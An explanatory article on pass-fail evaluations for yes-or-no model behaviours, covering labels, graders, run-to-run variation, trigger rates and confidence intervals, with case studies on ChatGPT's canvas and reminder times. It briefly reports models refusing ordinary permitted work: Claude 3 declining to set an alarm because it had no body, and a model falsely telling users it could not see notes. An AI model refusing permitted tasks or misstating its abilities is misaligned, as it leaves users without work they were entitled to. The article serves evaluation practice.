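# Pass-fail checks for yes-or-no behaviours of language models, and the labels they are scored against

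## What a pass-fail check is and what its labels are

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. Nobody can tell from its code what it will do with a particular request, so the companies that build products on language models run tests called evaluations, or "evals". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines an eval as giving an AI an input and then applying grading logic to its output.

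Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as clarity and thoroughness, comes in degrees. Other behaviours are yes-or-no, such as whether the model searched the web or whether it set a reminder for seven in the morning. A few lines of code can score these behaviours as pass or fail, but only after somebody has decided what the model should have done, and that decision is often harder to get right than the code.

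### Cases and checks

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a support assistant for an online shop. The assistant has three tools, for looking up orders, resetting passwords and answering common product questions. A tool is code written by a developer, and the model calls it by writing a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, such as `check_order_status` and an order number. Software around the model then runs the code and returns the result. The request stays in the transcript, the full record of the conversation, where other code can find it later.

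Say the shop's developers want to know whether the assistant looks up orders when it should. They start by writing labelled cases, each made up of a prompt or conversation and the behaviour that should follow it. One case might pair the message "Where is order 4417?" with the label "look up", and another might pair "Do you sell gift cards?" with "do not look up". People call these ground-truth labels because the evaluation treats them as correct, though they may be wrong.

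The check is the code that compares the label with the transcript:

```python
def check(transcript, label):
    looked_up = "check_order_status" in transcript.tools_called
    return looked_up == (label == "look up")
```

The check returns a pass if the assistant used the tool on a "look up" case or didn't use it on a "do not look up" case. It is also called a deterministic grader because it always returns the same verdict for the same transcript and label. When the model starts a tool or feature, this is called a trigger. Over-triggering is starting it on a case labelled as not needing it, and under-triggering is failing to start it on a case labelled as needing it.

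This check is crude because the code never reads the order number. An assistant that looked up order 4471 when the customer asked about 4417 would pass. This is a false pass, which means the check accepts a wrong or poor response. A false fail is when a check rejects an acceptable response. The OpenAI guide lists choosing the right tool and giving it the right inputs as two separate things to evaluate, and a developer who cares about both needs a second check.

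### What code, models and people grade well

Anthropic compares three kinds of grader: code, humans, and model judges, which are language models asked to grade another model's output.

Checks written in code are fast, cheap and easy to debug, and anyone can reproduce their verdicts. But they can reject a good answer because it comes in an unexpected form. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at the company then found, among other problems, that the grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% with the bugs fixed and a less constrained setup around the model, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the grading. A check for a yes-or-no behaviour has less room for this kind of error, because a tool call has a fixed name and there is little to parse.

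A model judge can assess qualities of free text that a simple string comparison can't, such as whether a reply was polite or explained a refund properly. But it costs more than code and can give different verdicts on the same response. OpenAI's guide lists two biases to watch for. The order in which a judge sees two responses can affect its verdict, and judges tend to prefer longer responses. According to the guide, strong judges such as GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Even at that rate, a judge can be wrong on many responses.

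Human graders set the standard against which developers calibrate model judges. They are slow and expensive, and experts disagree among themselves, sometimes a lot.

Anthropic advises using code where possible, a model judge where code won't do, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. This seems right for yes-or-no behaviours, with one reservation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to test whatever machines can score easily. For example, code can establish that the assistant called the lookup tool, but that is only a proxy for what the shop presumably wants to know, which is whether the customer found out where the parcel was.

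### Labels on conversations and verdicts on responses

People use the word "label" for two things. One is a label on a conversation, which records what should happen next. The other is a verdict on a response, which records whether the response was acceptable.

Both kinds of label appear in OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for managers. It tells teams to build a "golden set" of a few dozen example inputs matched to the outputs their experts want. Those are labels on conversations. It also tells teams to have a domain expert regularly audit any model judge for accuracy, which requires the expert to look at responses and give verdicts.

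Someone can label a conversation before any model has answered it, and developers can reuse that label for every model they test. A verdict applies to only one response, so a new model that answers differently needs a new verdict. A check produces this verdict automatically by combining the stored label with the new transcript. This makes checks easy to rerun, but it also means a wrong label does lasting damage, because every model that behaves well on that conversation fails.

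The check's result and a person's judgment of the response can also differ when the label is reasonable. Suppose a customer asks "Do you sell gift cards?" and the assistant, against the label, looks up the customer's last order, finds that it included a gift card, and gives a correct answer that mentions it. The check fails this response. A person reading it might find it fine, or might object that the assistant should not have opened the order. If the assistant instead calls the lookup tool for order 4417, as the label requires, but then misreports the delivery date, the check passes a response that no customer would accept.

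So when someone reports that a grader "agrees with human labels", it matters which labels they mean. A model judge can match experts closely on whether responses are acceptable, but this isn't evidence that anyone has correctly decided when the assistant should use the tool. Experts can also get the answer key wrong. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites an expert-written exam question about the rarest noble gas on Earth whose official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element that chemists do not expect to be a gas.

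### The check is deterministic and the model is not

A model can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same check and the same label. This usually happens because of sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same output.

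In practice it usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point can diverge.

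To see how often this happens, the company sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the company replaced the routines with ones whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

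The example also shows that completions with different text can get the same verdict. All 1,000 completions would have passed a check for the date of birth, though eight would have failed a check that required "Queens" as the next word.

Measurements of how far scores move between repeated runs differ quite a bit. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran models ten times each on 500 programming tasks, with software tests as the check. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, depending on the setup, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation. *MemCode* (2026) reports that six runs at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions about long conversations stayed within 0.84 points of each other. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) describes an agent for diagnosing software failures that scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs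 on a weaker model. Roughly a third of the cases passed in some of those runs but not in all three. On a stronger model, no method's runs differed by more than 4.5 points.

Programming and diagnosis involve many steps, so a small early difference between runs can grow. A single decision about whether to call a tool leaves less room for this. Changes in the model's decision between runs probably cluster near the decision boundary, the line between requests that should start a feature and those that should not. For example, the model will probably look up the order every time a customer asks "Where is order 4417?", but may do a lookup on only some runs for "Is it normal for parcels to take this long?" Developers can find such cases by running each case several times. Where customers need the right behaviour every time, developers can report pass^k, the probability that the model passes the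 same case in all of *k* attempts.

### Four outcomes and four rates

A single pass rate hides which way a model errs. Suppose the shop's developers have 100 labelled conversations, 20 with the label "look up" and 80 with the label "do not look up", and the assistant behaves like this:

| | Assistant looked up an order | Assistant did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: look up** | 15 (correct trigger) | 5 (under-triggering) |
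| **Label: do not look up** | 4 (over-triggering) | 76 (correct non-trigger) |

The check passes the 15 and the 76 and fails the other nine. Four rates summarise the table. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives their standard names and formulas and covers the same arithmetic for programs that sort texts into categories.

- The correct-trigger rate is the share of "should" cases in which the model acts: 15/20, or 75%. Statisticians call it recall.
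- The correct-non-trigger rate is the share of "should not" cases in which the model refrains: 76/80, or 95%. The statistical name is specificity.
- Precision is the share of the model's triggers that were right: 15/19, or about 79%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that pass: 91/100, or 91%.

People quote accuracy most often, but it can be very misleading when cases are unbalanced. Here, an assistant that never looked up an order would have 80% accuracy and a correct-trigger rate of zero.

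Precision and accuracy also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose the same assistant goes live with the same 75% and 95% rates, and only 20 of every 1,000 real conversations need a lookup. It gets 15 of those right, but also makes 49 unwanted lookups among the other 980. Accuracy has gone up to 94.6%, while precision has dropped to 23%, meaning that more than three quarters of its lookups are now unwanted. The correct-trigger and correct-non-trigger rates, reported as a pair, are therefore more likely to stay the same between a test set and a product, at least if the conversations within each group are similar in both.

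### How much a small set can show

If a model passes 45 of 50 cases, its pass rate on those cases is exactly 90%. But the developers mostly care about the much larger population of conversations the cases came from, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different rate. The 95% confidence interval for the population's pass rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

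Those numbers come from the Wilson interval. For *k* passes in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

With 45 and 50 this gives 87.1% plus or minus 8.5 points. The centre is below 90% because the formula in effect adds about two passes and two failures. The simpler textbook formula does not make this adjustment, and for a model that passed all 50 cases it would give an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both formulas on simulated evals and found that the textbook intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or a Bayesian equivalent for small sets.

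Anthropic suggests that teams start with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures, on the grounds that early changes to a product tend to have large effects. Fifty cases are enough to detect an improvement from 60% to 90%, but not one from 90% to 94%, which is a difference of only two conversations. With 450 passes out of 500, the interval narrows to between 87% and 92%.

The correct-trigger rate is based on only some of the cases. In the shop example, it is 75%, based on 20 conversations, with an interval from 53% to 89%. The correct-non-trigger rate is 95%, based on 80 conversations, with an interval from 88% to 98%. So a set of 100 cases gives a decent estimate of over-triggering but a very rough one of under-triggering.

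Running the same 50 cases ten times averages out the model's variation between runs, but the uncertainty about which conversations ended up in the set remains. For this reason, *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, reports Wilson intervals even for models at temperature 0. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If someone wrote the 50 cases by rewording five conversations ten times each, a model that mishandles one wording will probably mishandle several, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

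## When ChatGPT should open a canvas

On 3 October 2024 OpenAI added canvas to ChatGPT. Canvas is an editing panel beside the chat where the user and the model can both change a draft or a program. The user can edit the text directly, ask for a new version of a highlighted sentence, or ask for comments in the margin. Typing "use canvas" opens the panel, but the model can also open it on its own. Opening a canvas is therefore a yes-or-no decision on every request, and OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) calls defining when to do it a key challenge.

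In the announcement's two examples, ChatGPT should open a canvas for "Write a blog post about the history of coffee beans" but answer "Help me cook a new recipe for dinner" in the chat. Presumably the user will want to revise the blog post, but only needs the recipe to make dinner.

The check can use the same few lines of code as the one for the shop's order lookup. It doesn't cover what the model writes in the canvas, so a model that opens one for an essay about coffee passes even if the essay is terrible.

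### What 83% and 94% measure

OpenAI tracked the model's progress with over 20 automated evaluations and published results for a few of them. On the decision to open a canvas, the trained model reached 83% for writing and 94% for coding. OpenAI compared it with a prompted baseline, the original GPT-4o with written instructions about canvas and no extra training.

It isn't clear what the 83% is a percentage of. In one place OpenAI ties it to "correct triggers", which would make it the correct-trigger rate. In another it gives 83% and 94% as scores on the whole decision boundary, which sounds more like accuracy over both kinds of prompt. For coding, accuracy seems more likely to me, because OpenAI deliberately trained the model to open a canvas less readily there, and a 94% correct-trigger rate would be surprising after that.

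If 83% is the correct-trigger rate, it doesn't measure unwanted panels, since a model that opened a canvas for every writing prompt would score 100%. If 83% is accuracy on a set with equal numbers of "should open" and "should not open" prompts, the model could be right on 95% of the first kind and 71% of the second, or on 88% and 78%, and those two models would feel quite different to use.

OpenAI also did not publish how many prompts were in the sets, who labelled them, or how often the labellers agreed. A score of 83% has a Wilson confidence interval of 74% to 89% on 100 prompts, and 81% to 85% on 1,000. The rate of agreement may matter even more. If two careful people labelling the writing prompts independently agreed on only 85% of them, a model at 83% would match one person about as well as the other did and would have little room to improve, whereas if they agreed on 99%, the model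 would be making many real mistakes.

The comparison with the baseline is also hard to interpret. The text of the announcement gives no score for the baseline. OpenAI warns that such baselines are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so the gap between the trained model and the baseline depends partly on how well the prompt was written. A different prompt might do just as badly overall but spread its errors evenly across writing and coding.

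### Two models with the same score and opposite errors

For writing tasks, OpenAI prioritized getting the model to open a canvas when it should, accepting that it would also open one more often when it shouldn't. For coding tasks, OpenAI biased the model against opening a canvas, to avoid disrupting what it called power users.

An invented example shows what this choice involves. Suppose a test set has 200 prompts, 100 with the label "open" and 100 with the label "do not open", and two models behave as follows:

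| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a canvas on "open" prompts | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Opens a canvas on "do not open" prompts | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct-trigger rate | 90% | 70% |
| Correct-non-trigger rate | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Model A fails to open 10 canvases that people wanted and opens 30 that they didn't. Model B fails to open 30 that people wanted and opens 10 that they didn't. Accuracy counts every error the same, so the two models get the same score.

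To choose between them, the developers need to decide how bad each error is. Say a missed canvas is twice as bad as an unwanted one. The weighted total of errors is then 2 × 10 + 30 = 50 for Model A and 2 × 30 + 10 = 70 for Model B, so Model A is better. If an unwanted canvas is twice as bad, the totals swap and Model B is better. OpenAI's policies suggest something like Model A for writing and something like Model B for coding.

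The same reasoning gives a rule for a single prompt. Let $p$ be the probability that this user wants a canvas, $C_m$ the cost of a missed canvas and $C_u$ the cost of an unwanted one. Opening the panel has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_u$, and not opening it has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Opening is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_m}$$

If a missed canvas and an unwanted one are equally bad, the model should open a canvas when the probability that the user wants one is more than one half. If a missed canvas is twice as bad as an unwanted one, the threshold falls to one third, and if the reverse is true, it rises to two thirds. Developers adjust a language model's threshold indirectly, by changing its training examples, and then measure the new threshold.

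Which model is better also depends on how often real prompts call for a canvas. Suppose only 100 of every 1,000 live requests do. At the same error rates, Model A would miss 10 canvases and open 270 unwanted ones, while Model B would miss 30 and open 90 unwanted ones. Model A misses 20 fewer canvases but opens 180 more unwanted ones, so it is better only if a missed canvas is more than nine times as bad as an unwanted one. On the balanced test set, Model A was better if a missed canvas was even slightly worse than an unwanted one. A team that chooses its trade-off on a balanced set could easily ship a model that opens far too many canvases.

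OpenAI gave no reason for favouring triggers in writing. I suspect that someone who asks for an essay usually expects to revise it, while a programmer often wants a short snippet to paste into an editor they already have open. How much an error matters can also change while the test set stays the same. During the beta, people chose canvas from a menu of models. In December 2024 OpenAI took it out of beta for all ChatGPT users, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Canvas feature is a real-time editor*. An unwanted panel is probably more annoying to someone who never chose the feature.

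### Where the labels came from

Karina Nguyen led the research for canvas at OpenAI, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Karina Nguyen*. Nguyen's descriptions of the team's process in two podcast interviews and a course lesson are the best public account of where the labels came from.

*Training the canvas* describes a four-step process. The team specifies how the model should behave, designs evaluations, tries to get the behaviour by prompting alone, and then post-trains the model, giving an already capable model further training on specific behaviours. Nguyen adds that the real work is messier, because evaluations turn up edge cases that force changes to the specification and, in turn, the training plan. The lesson also compares fixing a model's behaviour to fixing a software bug, in that once a developer can reliably reproduce the bad behaviour, they have a test for it.

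The team's first version of canvas was a tool that GPT-4o used by following a prompt. Nguyen told Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, that this partly worked, but that only post-training could fix some edge cases. Nguyen also said that a team should make sure, before training starts, that the prompted baseline fails the evaluation. If instructions alone get a model to 95%, the evaluation leaves almost no room for training to show an improvement.

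This is a sensible way to build a target for training, but it makes the comparison with the baseline less informative. Suppose two models each handle 80% of prompts correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If a team keeps only the prompts that one of them fails, that model scores 0% on the resulting set and the other scores about 80%, even though they are equally good. Nguyen doesn't say that the canvas team chose prompts this way, and a set can be hard for the baseline without being picked from its failures. Still, beating a baseline on a set designed for it to fail is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The 83% could also understate how well the model did on easy requests.

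The labels themselves came from people on the product side. In an interview on Lenny's Podcast, which Metacast's *OpenAI researcher on why soft skills are the future of work* (2025) transcribes, Nguyen describes asking product managers and "model designers", whose job is to shape how the model behaves, to go through user feedback or think up conversations. For each conversation they decided whether it should trigger a canvas, and Nguyen calls the result a ground-truth label. Nguyen would also ask product managers for a spreadsheet that recorded the model's current behaviour, the ideal behaviour and the reason for it. A row might look like this (the content is invented):

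| Conversation | Current behaviour | Ideal behaviour | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me a few ideas for a toast at my sister's wedding" | Opens a canvas | Answers in the chat | The user is still choosing an idea and has no draft to edit |

I think the "why" column is the most useful because it lets a second person disagree with the reason, not just the verdict. For example, someone could reasonably argue that a person asking for toast ideas is about to write a toast and would like somewhere to do it. The reasons also apply to similar prompts that nobody has written down yet.

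The team sometimes used these spreadsheets for evaluation and sometimes for training. Nguyen says that a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1, given the spreadsheet, can probably work out how to teach itself the behaviour. If the same rows were used for both, the score would partly measure memory, though nothing in the interview suggests this happened. Even with separate rows, the same few people's idea of a good canvas would shape both the training data and the answer key. A high score would then show that the model had learned their idea, and OpenAI would still have to find out whether users shared it.

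OpenAI trained GPT-4o on synthetic data, meaning examples generated by another model, in this case o1-preview, and did not rely on human-written examples. In the Metacast transcript, Nguyen says synthetic data is cheaper and easier to scale than data collected from people, and that what users do after a launch can then shift it towards real behaviour. The team needed that correction because the first canvas labels were predictions, made before the feature had any users. Nguyen told Latent Space that nobody knows how people will use a new feature, which makes it hard to write an evaluation that simulates them.

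Training a model to open canvases can also damage its other behaviours. Nguyen's example comes from earlier work at Anthropic on Claude 3. Some of the training data taught the model that it had no physical body, while other data taught it to call functions, such as one for setting an alarm. These lessons conflicted, and the model sometimes refused to set an alarm because it had no body. A trigger check for canvas would not detect a problem like this, so the canvas team also tested the model's general abilities for regressions.

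### Canvas or data analysis

Nguyen said in an interview with Latent Space that one of the hardest boundaries was between canvas and ChatGPT's data-analysis tool, which writes and runs Python code, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. Both tools involve code, and the same prompt can call for either. A user who attaches a file and writes "Write Python to plot my monthly sales" might only want to see the plot, or might want a script to edit for a report that will run every month. The right label depends on what the user intends, which can't be determined from the message.

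A check that only records whether a canvas opened misses some failures. If the label is "do not open" because the user wants a chart, a model that prints the charting code in the chat without running it would pass. The label therefore has to specify which tool the model should use. The number of tool combinations grows quickly, since a user might select a paragraph in a canvas and ask for a web search about it, or ask for an image to go with a draft. The team did not test canvas against every other ChatGPT feature, which Nguyen said would take forever.

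For some prompts, it is acceptable either to open a canvas or not to. Developers can leave these prompts out, accept both behaviours, or ask the labellers to pick one. Leaving them out makes the score look better and hides the borderline cases where users will disagree with ChatGPT's choice. Having labellers pick one means that some acceptable responses are marked as failures.

### Edit the passage or rewrite the document

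The model makes another yes-or-no decision when the user asks for a change to an open canvas. It can edit only the relevant passage or rewrite the whole document. OpenAI trained the model to make a targeted edit when the user had selected text, and otherwise to favour a rewrite.

The team preferred rewrites because the model was better at them. In the Metacast transcript, Nguyen says that the team saw at launch that rewrites were of much higher quality, and that the model was weak at producing code diffs, which are lists of exact changes to a program. The label therefore reflected one model's weakness as well as what users wanted, so a model that edits better should be scored against different labels.

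The rule did change. *Training the canvas* says that the model should also make a targeted edit when the instruction makes the passage clear, as in "change the second paragraph to be shorter". Under the rule in the October announcement, the model would have been expected to respond to that request with a rewrite if no text was selected. A model that shortened only the second paragraph would therefore fail against a label from the old rule and pass against one from the new rule.

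A big advantage of the selection rule is that developers can label test cases without guessing what the user meant. They select a sentence in a document and attach a request, and the label "targeted edit" follows from how they built the case. A check could then confirm that the text outside the selection stayed the same. OpenAI has not published how its own check works, and this version would fail some correct edits. If a programmer selects the name of a function and asks for a better one, the model has to change the name everywhere else in the program too, or the program will break.

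OpenAI reports that the canvas model did 18% better than the prompted baseline on targeted edits, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement. If the baseline chose correctly 50% of the time, the canvas model would be at 68% in the first case and 59% in the second.

### Comments and human raters

Canvas can also add comments to a draft. To create training data for this, the team had o1 simulate a conversation. The model wrote a document, the team inserted a user message asking for a critique, and the model then commented on its own text.

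OpenAI found it easy to automate the evaluation of triggering and editing decisions, with thorough manual review, but particularly hard to measure the quality of comments automatically. It therefore used human raters for the comments, and they put the canvas model ahead of the prompted baseline by 30% in accuracy and 16% in quality. OpenAI doesn't define either measure or give the number of raters, and the percentages have the same ambiguity as the 18% for edits.

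Code could check that each comment points to a passage that exists, or that the model left comments when the user asked for them. It couldn't check whether a comment is useful, because "consider making this clearer" attached to a random sentence would pass both checks.

Nguyen describes a general version of this split in the Metacast transcript. Pass-fail checks are used for decisions and for details with a single right value, such as the time in a reminder. Quality is measured by human win rate, which is how often people choose the new model's response as the best of several models' responses to the same prompt. Nguyen told Latent Space that for the quality of writing in general, the team worked with model designers on rubrics, such as what makes an email good, and people graded against them.

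Win rates measure how often raters prefer a model's responses, which a trigger check can't, but they don't replace the check. If raters compare two blog posts about coffee, one in a canvas and one in the chat, they will probably choose the better post. A model could therefore win that comparison even if it opens canvases at the wrong times.

### Line counts, blocks and formats

OpenAI later told users, in *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT would typically open a canvas when it generated more than 10 lines of content or detected that an editing interface would help. Claude has a similar feature called artifacts. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them* lists four criteria for creating one: the content is significant and self-contained, typically over 15 lines; the user is likely to want to edit or reuse it; it is complex and makes sense without the conversation;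 and the user is likely to come back to it. Anthropic moved to a new kind of artifact on 16 September 2026 and kept the 15-line guideline.

A line count makes a poor label, even though code can apply it. It depends on the response. Two models can answer the same prompt in 8 lines and 14 lines, so the prompt has no label until somebody has seen an answer. It also conflicts with OpenAI's October announcement, which used a dinner recipe as an example of what belongs in the chat. A recipe with its ingredients and steps will often run past 10 lines. Under Anthropic's criteria, a recipe might well count as an artifact, since people go back to recipes. A line count would also keep a five-line email to a landlord out of the canvas, though its author may revise it six times.

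OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and on 28 May it removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Paying users could keep using canvas for a limited time through older models. OpenAI replaced canvas with writing blocks and code blocks, which are editable areas inside the chat. *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT usually puts code in a code block and may put text in a writing block when the user is likely to revise or reuse it. This mostly removes the decision about where to put code. A block in the middle of a reply interrupts a programmer less than a panel that takes over half the screen, so there is less reason to avoid using one.

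ChatGPT still has to decide when to open a separate block for writing, and some users dislike how it decides. On OpenAI's forum, skyonlyone, in *Please Add an Option to Disable Automatic Canvas or Writing Blocks*, describes writing long fiction in the chat and sometimes getting a separate block even after asking for plain text. In *Feature request*, another user points out that ChatGPT had a setting for canvas but apparently has none for writing blocks. *Canvas again* instead asks OpenAI to bring the canvas panel back, because it kept a whole project together in a way that blocks don't. These posts show that people differ a lot in how much an unwanted panel bothers them, so a single threshold for everyone will annoy some users, though a handful of posts can't show how common either complaint is.

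skyonlyone's complaint also suggests some very cheap labelled cases. Developers can take any prompt with the label "open" and add "reply in plain chat text, with no separate block". The label flips to "do not open", and nobody has to guess at the user's intent. Adding "use canvas" to the recipe prompt flips it the other way. These cases test whether the model obeys an explicit instruction, which is easier than guessing what someone wants, but a failure on one of them is very hard to excuse.

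On 7 October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT with a feature called Intelligent UI. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the model can now combine text, diagrams and interactive elements such as calculators or bill splitters, and it can automatically choose the format, which may be plain text. A yes-or-no label no longer fits this decision well. For "How should four of us split this dinner bill?", a bill splitter and two lines of arithmetic might both be fine, but an essay on tipping etiquette would not. The label could instead be a list of acceptable formats, and the check would pass any response that used one of them. The code would barely change, but the labellers would have to agree on which formats belong on the list.

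## Stating a time correctly in reminders and answers

In January 2025, OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, which let users ask for a reminder at a set time or for recurring work, such as a new story every day. Nguyen, who supervised the project, told Latent Space that people had already been asking ChatGPT for reminders, even though they knew it couldn't set them.

A reminder can be easier to label than a canvas because the user often states the right answer. *Karina Nguyen on Model Training and AI Product*, an unofficial summary of Nguyen's Lenny's Podcast interview, gives an example of a pass-fail check in which the model should output "7:00 PM" if the user says "7:00 PM". This check isn't subjective, but people write the same time in many ways, and many requests don't say exactly which time the user means.

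### From matching text to comparing times

The simplest check looks for the expected text in the reply:

```python
def check(reply):
    return "7:00 PM" in reply
```

This produces false fails on "I'll remind you at 7 p.m." and "Your reminder is set for 19:00", and false passes on "I cannot set a reminder for 7:00 PM" and "I've moved your reminder from 7:00 PM to 8:00 PM". The refusal is a realistic failure. Nguyen describes a similar case in the Stanford lecture *RL as a Co-Design of Product and Research*, where a model told users it couldn't see notes even though it had a tool for viewing them.

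Developers can remove most of the false fails by normalising the answer, which means rewriting equivalent forms in one standard form before comparing them. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which introduces the calendar arithmetic benchmark CivilTime-Bench, describes a normaliser that fills in missing seconds, writes the offset +0330 as +03:30 and removes surrounding prose. The normaliser doesn't use the label or do calendar arithmetic. Both rules are worth copying, because a normaliser that searched the reply for the right answer would pass "not 7:00 PM but 8:00 PM" when the label is 7:00 PM, and one that did arithmetic could correct the model's mistakes.

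Normalising doesn't help with the refusal, which contains a perfectly good time. For a reminder, the tool call is better evidence than the reply. Suppose the reminder tool takes a local time and the name of a time zone. The check can then be:

```python
from datetime import datetime, timezone
from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo

def instant(r):
    local = datetime.fromisoformat(r["time"])   # 2026-12-08T19:00:00
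    zone = ZoneInfo(r["time_zone"])             # America/New_York
    return local.replace(tzinfo=zone).astimezone(timezone.utc)

def check(reminders, label):
    return len(reminders) == 1 and instant(reminders[0]) == instant(label)
```

The code converts both times to UTC, the world's reference time, and compares them. A refusal now fails because it creates no reminder, and a model that sets two reminders to be safe also fails.

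This check would still pass a model that set the reminder for 7:00 PM but told the user 8:00 PM, so developers need a second check that uses the normaliser to compare the reply with the tool call. The check can also miss errors in repeating reminders. In December, 7:00 PM in New York is midnight UTC. A model that schedules a daily reminder for midnight UTC would pass in December, but the reminder would arrive at 8:00 PM once the clocks went forward in March. For repeating reminders, the check should compare times on dates before and after a clock change.

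### Six requests and their labels

Many reminder cases need a frozen clock, a stored time that the test software gives the model in place of the real one. In the invented cases below, the user writes on Tuesday 8 December 2026.

| Request | Time and place of writing | Does the label depend on the clock? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remind me at 7:00 PM to call Ana" | 3:00 PM, New York | Yes | 7:00 PM that day |
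| "Remind me at 7 to call Ana" | 11:00 PM, New York | Yes | Ask the user |
| "Remind me in two hours to call Ana" | 3:00 PM, New York | Yes | 5:00 PM that day |
| "Remind me at midnight on Friday to send the form" | 3:00 PM, New York | No | Ask the user |
| "Remind me to join a call at 3:00 PM New York time on 18 March 2027" | 3:00 PM, London | No | 7:00 PM in London on 18 March |
| "Remind me at 1:30 AM on 7 November 2027 to restart the server" | 3:00 PM, New York | No | Ask the user |

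Even for the plain time, the label depends on when the user wrote, because the user didn't give a date. If the user had written at 8:00 PM, the label would be 7:00 PM the next day.

The correct label for a reminder to phone a friend "at 7" depends on when the user asks for it. At three in the afternoon, "at 7" almost certainly means 7:00 PM. At eleven at night, the next seven o'clock is 7:00 AM, which is early to phone a friend, so the model should ask. It could instead set the reminder for 7:00 AM and say so clearly in the reply. This saves the user a step if the guess is right, but if it's wrong, a user who has already put the phone down won't see the mistake. This response fails if the label is "ask the user", so the labellers need to decide whether it should.

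The correct time for "in two hours" depends on the current time. If developers freeze the clock for the test, they can set it to 11:30 PM and check whether the model also changes the date. If they instead compute the label from the real time at each run, a failure at 11:30 PM would be hard to reproduce the next morning. The check should allow a minute or so of difference, because the model takes time to respond.

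"Midnight on Friday" could mean the start of Friday or the end of it, and a wrong guess makes the reminder 24 hours early or late. A test case that used "11:59 PM on Friday" instead would have only one correct label, because that time is unambiguous.

The user gave a date, a time and a zone for the call, so there is one right answer, though it is easy to get wrong. London is usually five hours ahead of New York, but on 18 March 2027 it is only four hours ahead, because American clocks go forward on 14 March and British clocks on 28 March. A model that adds the usual five hours would send the reminder an hour after the call started.

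In the last case, New York's clocks go back from 2:00 AM to 1:00 AM, so 1:30 AM happens twice. The reminder tool above has no way to specify which one is meant, and Python uses the first 1:30 by default. To distinguish them, the tool would need to accept a UTC offset, which is −04:00 for the first and −05:00 for the second. In spring the clocks skip an hour, so there is no 2:30 AM in New York on 14 March 2027, and the check above would treat a reminder for 2:30 as one for 3:30.

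In CivilTime-Bench, the expected answer can be a pair of instants when a time happens twice, or "abstain" when a time doesn't exist. These labels depend on clock-change rules, which governments sometimes alter, so the benchmark uses a fixed version of the time-zone database.

### Copying, computing and knowing the time

Checks with the same label, "7:00 PM", can test three different behaviours. If the user says "Remind me at 7:00 PM", the model only has to copy the time. If the user says "Remind me in four hours" and the prompt gives the current time as 3:00 PM, the model has to add four hours. If the prompt doesn't give the current time, the model also has to find it out, for example by calling a clock tool. Developers can't tell from a single pass rate over all three cases whether to fix the model's arithmetic or give it a clock.

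CivilTime-Bench mostly tests whether a model can calculate times, since any question that needs a current time states it. It has 10,000 evaluation questions generated by code and another 500 in more natural language, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. On the 500, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. These were all small or cheap models, so their scores are little guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. A model that can run code can also use a time-zone library for the arithmetic.

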